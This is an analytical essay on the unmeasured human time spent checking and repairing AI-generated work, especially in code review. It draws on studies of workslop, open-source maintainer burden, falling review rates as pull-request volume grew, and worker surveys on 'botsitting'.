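The economist Collins (2025) argues in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that the survey did not measure a loss of productivity. People were sending each other bad documents long before AI, and the researchers did not ask how long those took to fix. They also did not ask about good AI-generated work or the time AI had saved. Somebody who sends a sloppy AI-written memo might have written a sloppy one anyway, and the AI version may be better.

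The survey's wording is another problem. It asked respondents whether they had received work that they believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low quality or apparently low effort, so they were guessing how the sender had made it. About 10% said that receiving workslop made them think *more* highly of a colleague, which Collins takes as a sign that some people answered carelessly.

Even the time lost is uncertain. BetterUp describes the 1 hour 56 minutes as the loss per incident, but Collins, who read the questionnaire, says the question was about time spent over the past month. If the figure covers the whole month, a cost of $186 would imply pay of about $96 an hour, which seems high for ordinary desk workers. *Workslop*, a preprint from the same team, gives an average of 3.4 hours a month, which would imply a more believable $55 an hour.

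The preprint covers 962 workers, of whom 38% had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. These shares are so close to the published ones that the preprint probably uses much the same data and isn't a replication. It adds that sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged it, or felt unable to speak up at work.

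A survey of Microsoft employees gives better evidence that the problem isn't peculiar to BetterUp's survey. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 employees and included an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered the question, 187 (18.9%) described senders who had moved work onto the recipient. They raised this unprompted, but their replies show only that the problem bothers them, not how often it happens.

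Some of their examples are quite petty, which makes them convincing. One person wrote a document, and a colleague summarised it with AI, then asked them whether the summary was correct. Others asked a colleague a question and received an AI's answer, when they could have asked the AI themselves.

### Who gains and who pays

When a sender passes on an agent's work unchecked, the sender saves time and the receiver has to check it. This can happen even among reasonable people, as an invented example shows. Suppose a report takes three hours to write by hand and 20 minutes to read. With an agent, the sender spends ten minutes on the instructions and would need another hour to check and correct the report. A reader who receives it unchecked needs two hours, because the reader doesn't know what the sender asked for and can't see what the agent did.

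| Minutes spent | Sender | Each reader | Total with one reader | Total with five readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 180 | 20 | 200 | 280 |
| Agent, sender checks | 70 | 20 | 90 | 170 |
| Agent, nobody checks before sending | 10 | 120 | 130 | 610 |

Checking before sending is best for the group in both cases, but the sender spends an hour on it and other people get the saving. With one reader, sending the report unchecked still takes less time overall than writing it by hand, although the reader loses 100 minutes. With five readers who each check it separately, sending it unchecked is by far the worst option. Collins's objection matters because a survey that counts only the readers' time would find a loss in both cases, even though the organisation saves time when there is one reader.

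Choudhuri and colleagues connect this to a long-standing problem in CSCW, in which a technology benefits one person by giving work to another who does not share the benefit. For example, a shared calendar is convenient for the manager who schedules meetings, but only if everyone else keeps their own entries up to date.

Reputation probably reduces the problem, since colleagues remember who sends them rubbish, but it also leads them to spend time checking the sender's good work too. One Microsoft employee said that after receiving slop, "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person".

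Reputation also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Choudhuri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who disclosed it were trusted less and seemed less competent. When senders say nothing, recipients use clues such as stock phrases to judge whether anyone read the document before sending it. A warning label is not much better than saying nothing. One employee hated receiving AI-generated documents marked "please verify for accuracy", because the sender seemed to be "subcontracting the work to ME".

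Employers can make this worse by rewarding visible use of AI. Another employee admitted dumping work into an AI tool like everyone else, "because they tell me to".

### Open-source maintainers

Reputation is even weaker when the sender is a stranger. Anyone can propose a change to most open-source software by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, review before merging it into the code. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, with a polished description and tests, but a maintainer still has to work out whether the change is correct and whether it belongs in the project.

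*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had reviewed code. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI.

Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem for 60.7% and a major one for 25.9%. Nearly everyone (90.8%) said they communicated differently when reviewing AI-written work. Many now asked for evidence that the code worked, or had to work out what the change was for. Some had become blunter and less willing to teach. One had "stopped writing long educational comments" on pull requests that looked like unedited AI output.

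Most reviewers also had rules for deciding what to review. Before starting on an AI-written pull request, 66.5% wanted it to pass the project's automatic tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Nearly two-thirds postponed or skipped pull requests with vague or generic descriptions, and about half did the same with very large changes that were not broken into parts. Only 13.4% said they left AI-written work until last, and 19.2% applied the same requirements for review to everyone.

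Rahman and colleagues call missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt". The reviewer has to supply whatever the sender doesn't, and the rules return some of that work to the sender. For at least some changes, passing tests does not make up for what is missing. The survey asked respondents about a change meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. If it passed the tests, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation when a person had written it, compared with 19.7% when an AI had. Some of this gap may come from the survey itself, which always asked about the human-written version first and worded the two questions slightly differently.

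The increases in volume are also respondents' impressions, and the sample may overrepresent people with complaints. The researchers collected nearly 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses.

Agent-written pull requests don't always create work for someone else. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

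When maintainers protect themselves from careless contributors, they may also turn away careful ones, because a newcomer who understands every line of a change can look much like one who hasn't read it. In a study of 294 projects cited by Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, changed its rules because of such submissions. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run.) *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that LLVM had always received nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal ban. The number of AI-assisted ones rose during 2025, so the project's developers wrote a policy, which they were still revising in January 2026.

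LLVM's AI contribution policy requires every contribution to have a human author who vouches for its value. LLVM calls this "human in the loop", and the human is the contributor, who must check the work before a maintainer sees it. *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026) states a "golden rule" that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. LLVM calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it extracts design and review work from the maintainers.

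The project also forbids people to use AI tools on problems labelled "good first issue". These are usually not urgent, and a maintainer could often fix one faster than explain it to a beginner. The project keeps them for newcomers to learn from, in the hope that some will become maintainers. If an agent fixes the problem, the maintainer still has to review the code, but no newcomer learns from the work.

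The rule about vouching is harder to enforce, because a contributor can vouch for code without having read it, and a maintainer may have to review much of the code to find out.

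## What happened to code review as output grew

Code review is the best-recorded case of people checking AI output. On most software teams, a second person reviews each pull request before anyone merges it. Platforms such as GitHub record who commented on particular lines, asked for changes, approved or rejected, and when. These records begin years before coding agents existed, so researchers can compare reviewing before and after they arrived. Few offices keep similar records of how colleagues check each other's reports.

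Agarwal and colleagues list purposes of code review besides finding defects, such as spreading knowledge of the code, training newcomers and keeping a team aware of what is changing. They also cite earlier research that links participation in review to later software quality. But the review records show only that somebody approved a change, not whether that person read it.

### A company told to double its output

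*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer emailed the development staff a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no token budget for its AI tools.

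It reached the target in April 2026. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. More developers were active too, so the total grew 3.1-fold. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. AI may not account for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers who had started using AI with other developers in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold.

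The number of reviewers also rose only 1.5 times, so the company had about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
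| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a review with a human comment "substantive" and an approval without one "silent". They removed automated accounts before counting because bots had made about half of the comments. Including those would have made human review look much more thorough than it was.

AI review overtook human review within months of the email. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Some of the fall in human review therefore came from company policy rather than from reviewers falling behind, but the records don't show how much.

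### The shares in absolute numbers

Percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests more than tripled. For every 100 in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages to those totals gives the following counts.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
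| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

About nine times as many changes had no human review. The number with no human comment, which also includes silent approvals, quadrupled from 61 to 245.

This calculation works only if the volume and the shares start from the same period. The volume baseline is January to April 2025, but He and colleagues do not date the starting shares. If the periods match, the table implies that, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, commented reviews per reviewer rose by about a tenth and silent approvals per reviewer nearly doubled. In the study's separate measurements, the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The baselines therefore seem to match, at least closely.

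The ninefold increase is still less certain than the fourfold one because it starts from a small number. If 15% rather than 11% of pull requests had gone without human review at the start, the increase would be six- or sevenfold. The fourfold increase would change much less.

Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, and reviewers as a group commented on more. They may have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest quickly. They may also have read carefully and approved without comment, either because a small, correct change needed none or because an AI reviewer had already raised the same point. He and colleagues did not measure reading time, so they can't separate these cases.

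Waiting times suggest that careful review remained slow. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging, and this figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a human comment, the equivalent figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because fewer pull requests received human comments.

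Reviewers did not seem to approve AI-written changes more readily than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-labelled ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the June 2025 email, AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. In a much larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited by Rahman and colleagues, people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

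### Reverts and fixes

As review thinned, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly. Each developer made an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts at the usage levels of April 2026, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If thinner review had let through many more bad changes, reverts should have become more common relative to other pull requests.

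He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging another kind of change, but also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They were busier after merging AI-written changes, with no sign that they spent a larger share of their effort on fixes.

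This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because the number of changes with no human review rose so much that a large effect on reverts should have been visible. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts, or AI reviewers may now catch them instead. The defects may also take longer to appear.

He and colleagues treat all these measures as coarse. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. Counting reverts misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain, and the researchers had no record of service failures. They also didn't know which files each change touched, so a fix opened a few days later might concern an unrelated bug. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. Even the merge rate, which fell only from 91% to 85%, is weak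 evidence of quality when the people who decide what to merge are checking less of the code.

One result points the other way, as bug-fix pull requests per developer rose about 2.6 times, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues did not have the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Part of the rise may also come from how they sorted pull requests, which was mainly by title. AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so their fixes are easier to recognise as fixes.

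The company is also unusual in having keen management, many new projects and generous AI budgets. The review figures cover only this company over time, with no comparison company whose output stayed steady, so they cannot show how much of the decline came from volume alone.

### What reviewers reported

Records like these show what reviewers did but not how they experienced it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, choosing most of them because they reviewed a great deal. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there and analysed 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people they emailed. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

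Of the people asked about the previous six weeks, 62% had found it difficult to keep up with the code they were expected or wanted to review, and 18% had not. Compared with the time before authors used AI, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier. The next table shows how often specific problems occurred and how respondents thought they had changed.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
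|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| They spent extra time on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Of the respondents, 56% said review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. They also reported less patience and focus for it, with 53% agreeing and 19% disagreeing.

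The interviews suggest that the pressure on reviewers came from both colleagues and leaders. Some reviewers hurried because colleagues were waiting, and one said of people submitting code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders assumed AI could do a job in 40 minutes and didn't allow time for review. Each review could also take more effort. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly, but they can no longer assume that the colleague wrote it or read it. One now checked every pull request as closely as an intern's.

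Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had moved towards larger questions, such as whether the design made sense. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had already dealt with minor faults. But 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring, a loss that a count of reverts would not measure. One reviewer described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

These comparisons rely on memory, and most had about 300 respondents. Asking people to recall the time before AI may have encouraged them to blame AI for other changes. People frustrated by review may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it. But reviewers have little reason to exaggerate how often they do a poor job, and their admission that they review less thoroughly fits the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted at another company.

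### Where the survey contradicted the interviews

Prominent complaints in the interviews were that authors sent back revisions that ignored reviewers' comments, that agents repeated the same mistake in one pull request after another, and that authors had less respect for reviewers' time. Survey respondents leaned towards saying that all three problems had become less common. For ignored comments, 31% said the problem had become rarer and 24% said it had become more frequent. For repeated mistakes, the figures were 32% and 24%.

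The two groups also disagreed about descriptions. Interviewees said that descriptions written by AI often left out the reason for a change, but 47% of respondents said pull requests lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Both may be right, since a human author in a hurry might once have written nothing, and even an incomplete AI description could be an improvement.

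Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had a harder time because they were senior developers with heavy review loads. Some also worked in a repository with a lot of old code, where AI tools made more mistakes. The random sample is therefore a better guide to the typical reviewer. But if a few people do much of the reviewing, the typical reviewer's experience may differ from what happens to a typical pull request. In a study by He and colleagues, a few very busy reviewers strongly affected the averages at their company, so interviews with such people are useful.

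### Using AI to keep up

An obvious response to more AI-written code is to have AI review it. Nearly everyone Newman and colleagues surveyed had seen AI comments on pull requests, and 82% had used AI for their own reviews. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% said it had made them faster. Few said it had made them worse or slower at reviewing.

Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use in review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. The measures were whether people had used AI for review, whether they had seen its comments, and how often they did each. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who had not.

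People with too much to review have more reason to try AI review, so this doesn't mean that it made the problem worse. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day reviewing, and he might have coped even worse without it. To measure the effect of AI review, researchers would have to give it to some overloaded developers and not others, then compare how they managed.

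AI review also creates work. Among respondents, 89% had checked whether AI comments on a pull request were valid or relevant. More than half said that, at least half the time, AI comments missed important issues (54%) or were too long or complicated (53%). After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough themselves. Saving a few minutes on each review may make little difference to someone who has many more reviews to do. The remedy respondents rated most helpful was for authors to check their own changes before asking anyone else to.

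### Review in open AI projects

The company that He and colleagues studied might be an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI, using public records from 2,135 of their code repositories. The study compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

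To identify AI-written changes, they looked for traces that coding tools leave, such as a line in the description of a saved change. They found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end. Many tools leave no trace, so this is a minimum, and the "non-AI" group contains some AI-written code. They separated out accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, which they call "fleet operators".

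In June 2026, people reviewed 71.2% of AI-written pull requests and 78.8% of the others. The gap almost disappears, with rates of 78.1% and 78.2%, when Bodkin and colleagues calculate a rate for each repository and give more weight to those with more regular contributors. The overall figures therefore don't show that reviewers skip AI-written changes.

Both results can be true. For example, suppose a team of 90 people reviews 80% of its pull requests, a team of 10 reviews 60%, and neither treats AI-written changes differently.

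| | Team of 90 | Team of ten | Share reviewed, counting every pull request equally | Share reviewed, weighting by team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written pull requests | 500 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| Other pull requests | 950 | 50 | 79% | 78% |

The small team reviews less and produces half of the AI-written changes, so it lowers the combined review rate for those changes. When the rates are weighted by team size, the small team counts for only a tenth of the average in both rows. The real data fit this pattern, with AI-written changes concentrated in projects that review less of everything. However, the weighted rates are uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction, so reviewers may still treat AI-written changes slightly differently.

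The weighted rates are better for judging whether teams are more lenient towards AI. Counting every pull request equally gives a better measure of how much AI-written code nobody else has reviewed, and by that count nearly three in ten had no human review.

Comments fell much more clearly than review rates. In June 2026, reviewers left 1.44 comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes and 1.82 on others, or 36% and 46% of the early 2024 rate. Much of the fall came from longer pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues' totals imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026, both for pull requests with traces of AI and for those without. Over the same period, the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600.

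The line count includes automatically generated files, which few people would read closely anyway. Still, reviewers were writing fewer comments on larger changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 repeat reviewers in public projects that received agents' pull requests approved more and commented less over time, though the agents' code may have improved.

Review fell most among the fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and did not check what they submitted, so some may have been making routine updates that needed little review.

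Across all the accounts, the published figures imply that the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 76% to 68%, largely because some projects joined the data later or became more active. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, the share was 76% in early 2024 and 78% in June 2026. Merged pull requests per month in those repositories grew by about half, while the total at the company told to double its output roughly tripled. Comments per thousand lines in the 332 repositories still fell, by about half on changes without traces of AI and by more on changes with them.

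## Why the work is not counted, and how large it is

Code review leaves a record, but most other supervision of AI leaves almost none. When an analyst corrects a quarterly report written by an agent, even her timesheet will probably show only "quarterly report".

Organisations mostly count what their software already records. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, an article by a company that sells AI software to businesses, lists AI licences, prompts, agents built and time saved as examples. Merged changes are also easy to count, and the company that told its developers to double their output used them as its target. Checking is harder to count because people do it a few minutes at a time between other tasks. It usually has no budget and no owner, so nobody has the job of measuring it.

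Workers also hide evidence of this work. In a survey by Glean, 32% said they hid their AI use and 33% said they played down how much it helped. Someone who lets his manager believe he wrote a report himself can't ask for half an hour to correct the agent's draft. A third of workers exaggerated their AI skills, and spending a morning fixing an agent's mistakes makes them look less skilled. Some may prefer not to report this time because a manager who knows about it can set a quota for it.

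### An example in minutes

Suppose an employee has a task that takes 90 minutes by hand, and an agent does it in 4 minutes. She spends 12 minutes giving the agent context, 2 answering approval prompts, 15 checking the result, 10 repairing it and 6 explaining it to a colleague. These figures are invented, but the time can be added up the same way for any task.

A dashboard that compares the task's usual time with the agent's running time shows 86 minutes saved. After the 45 minutes she spent on supervision, the employee saved 45 minutes if she did something else while the agent ran, or 41 if she sat and watched it. The colleague who listened to the explanation lost 6 minutes.

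In general:

$$D = M - G$$

$$N = M - (C + A + K + R + H) - F$$

D is the saving shown on the dashboard, M is the time the task takes by hand, and G is the agent's running time. N is the true saving in human time, after subtracting the time spent on context (C), approvals (A), checking (K), repair (R) and handing over (H). F, which is zero in the example, is the time people later lose to errors nobody caught.

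The dashboard figure doesn't include any human time. If the employee skipped the checking, and so found nothing to repair, the dashboard would still show 86 minutes. She would spend only 20 minutes, and the true saving would be 70 minutes minus F, the time the missed errors take up later. Skipping the check is therefore worthwhile for the organisation only if F is less than 25 minutes.

Such a dashboard can also show time saved when the employee has lost time. If a task that would take the employee 40 minutes to do alone needed the same 45 minutes of supervision, the employee would lose 5 minutes while the dashboard showed 36 saved.

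M is usually a guess as well, because nobody did the task by hand. If the task would actually have taken 60 minutes, the saving is 15 minutes. If nobody would have done it without an agent, the result may be useful, but it hasn't saved anyone 90 minutes.

### What workers report

Glean's survey, the Work AI Index 2026, puts a figure on this work. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) explains that it covered 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States and the rest were in Britain and Australia, and they answered in December 2025 and January 2026. On average they spent 6.4 hours a week on making AI usable, which Glean calls "botsitting". Supplying context took 2.3 hours, supervising output 2.2 and debugging mistakes 1.7. (These add up to 6.2 hours. Rounding or smaller chores, such as switching between tools, may explain the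 rest.)

The workers also estimated that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean treats this as a gross figure and subtracts the 6.4 hours, leaving 4.6. But the workers may well have subtracted their checking time before answering, in which case Glean subtracted it a second time. Neither the article nor the press release gives the wording of the question they were asked.

Respondents said that AI automated 27% of their work output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. This is some evidence for Glean's reading, because if Glean got its 11 hours that way, the figure is gross. But it would then be a share of output converted into hours, not a direct estimate of time.

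Even if the 11 hours are a gross figure, how much is left depends on which hours one subtracts. The 6.4 hours made up 37% of the time respondents spent with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. Another 27%, nearly five hours, went to learning tools and building agents. Subtracting those hours too would leave nothing of the 11, though that is probably too harsh, because learning a tool has benefits later.

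Glean has an interest in the result because it sells a platform that gives AI tools access to a company's information, and its report attributes much of the extra work to AI that lacks such access. All the hours are workers' own estimates, and they cover every use of AI at work, including chatbots, so they don't measure agent supervision specifically. Glean's own checking is also imperfect, since its article *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* still has "x%" in place of several figures.

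ITPro's *'Botsitting' is destroying productivity* exaggerated the finding by describing the 6.4 hours as wasted. Glean says that verification and judgement are part of using AI responsibly, and an accountant who checks an agent's figures before signing them hasn't wasted her time. Some of the work is closer to waste. When the first answer wasn't good enough, 60% of users ran the same prompt through a second tool, and each time they had to explain the task again.

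In the Index, 74% of workers at organisations that measured only productivity admitted to "botshitting", Glean's term for shipping AI-generated work that they had not properly reviewed, did not fully understand or could not defend. At organisations that also measured quality, 64% admitted to it. The difference is consistent with people checking more when their employer cares about the result.

This evidence is weak, though. Glean's examples of the behaviour include using unapproved tools and blaming AI for one's own mistakes, so the gap may not be a gap in checking. Firms that measure quality may also be better run in other ways, or give people more time. And an employer can measure the quality of finished work without recognising the hours people spend checking it.

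### Felt and measured speed

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 real tasks. According to the blogger Dubach's summary, developers took 19% longer when they used AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. At those rates, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, and the developers would have believed it took about 80.

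The tools in that trial are long out of date. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that some studies of agentic coding tools available by spring 2026 found productivity gains of 35% to 40%. The trial is a poor guide to how fast developers work with agents now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. Its participants were experts doing familiar work, and they misjudged whether the tools made them faster or slower. Glean's figures of 11 hours and 6.4 hours are both impressions of this kind.

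METR has since studied how far AI speeds up research at a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

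METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measures how quickly the models improved, whereas the 2025 trial timed people doing tasks. A company could double its pace while its staff spent longer hours checking what the agents produced.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw people working longer hours at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed the company two days a week from April to December 2025 and conducted about forty interviews. Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more hours of the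 day, often without being asked.

Some of this was supervision. In a passage quoted in Willison's (2026) *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye describe workers who ran several agents in parallel, or wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version. Workers also revived tasks they had long put off, because AI could do them in the background. A dashboard would count each revived task as time saved, even though nobody would otherwise have spent that time.

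Some of the extra work fell on other people. Scientific American notes that engineers ended up helping colleagues finish incomplete software that the colleagues had made with AI. That help counts as repair in the accounting formula, even though it is done by someone other than the person who used the AI.

The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so the employees might have had a busy year anyway. It is better evidence of how the extra work arises than of how many hours it takes. It does suggest that people can fill the time they save with more work even when their employer sets no target.

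### From code to finished software

If checking and the other human stages of a job limit what agents can deliver, AI should increase finished products less than it increases activity. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

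The next table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as someone types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
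| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would see a 180% increase, and one who counted releases would see 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula for output is:

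$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}P^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here X is the AI's production and P is people's effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI's production while people's effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Increasing the AI's production without limit raises output by only 26% from its starting level, because people can't process any more.

The study did not measure how long anyone spent reviewing, so the claim that review is the bottleneck is an inference. Lines of code could also grow faster than releases because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same feature, or because a team that releases once a month can put more into each release. The same pattern appeared with autocomplete, which raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, so it predates the supervision of agents.

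Faster checking might not help much at the last stage. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps weren't good or people take time to find them.

### Whether the cost is temporary

Agents are improving quickly, so some of the time people spend on them is probably temporary. People spend less time repairing agents' work as agents make fewer mistakes, and less time approving actions when a classifier takes over most approvals. They also spend less time providing context when an agent can search the company's files, but only up to a point. Glean observes that an AI tool may find several forecasts without identifying the final one.

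Checking is harder to get rid of. An agent that is right more often doesn't make it any quicker to find out whether it is right this time, but it does make it more reasonable not to look. Suppose that a check takes 15 minutes and catches every error. It is worth doing if

$$p \times L > 15$$

where p is the chance of an error and L is the number of minutes an uncaught error costs.

Suppose a result takes 15 minutes to check. If the agent has a 10% chance of making an error that wastes five hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the check is worthwhile. If a better agent makes the same error 1% of the time, the expected loss falls to 3 minutes, and a sensible person stops checking every result. But the employer may then trust the agent with a bigger job, in which an error wastes 50 hours. The expected loss is 30 minutes again, and the bigger job probably takes longer than 15 minutes to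 check.

AI companies give their agents bigger jobs as the agents improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks for the company's researchers and succeeding more often, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). That is about 25 hours of agent activity for each day a person works, far more than anyone could watch. The figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much of their output was useful or how long people spent on it.

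*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Work that an agent finishes alone needs no repair, but unless the failures are obvious, someone still has to check which results are usable.

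The share of Google's new code that AI generates and human developers then review rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. One complex code migration took a sixth of the time that such work had taken a year earlier. Both facts are consistent with people at the company writing much less code and reading much more of it.

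Google DeepMind's figures from autumn 2026 are the most direct evidence that people are still needed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that parts of AI research were becoming automated but humans remained involved. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the report's numbers. As of September, AI wrote 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind, but only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people still had to set the direction, correct the AI over several rounds or rewrite parts by hand. If the 91.3% and 11.9% figures describe the same set of changes, AI wrote at least 79% of them with that kind of help.

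The 88.1% figure is based on rounds of instruction, not time. A change that took three one-line replies is grouped with one that took a day of rewriting, and a change in the autonomous group may have taken someone an hour to review. The figure also comes from a single measurement, so it can't show whether the share is falling.

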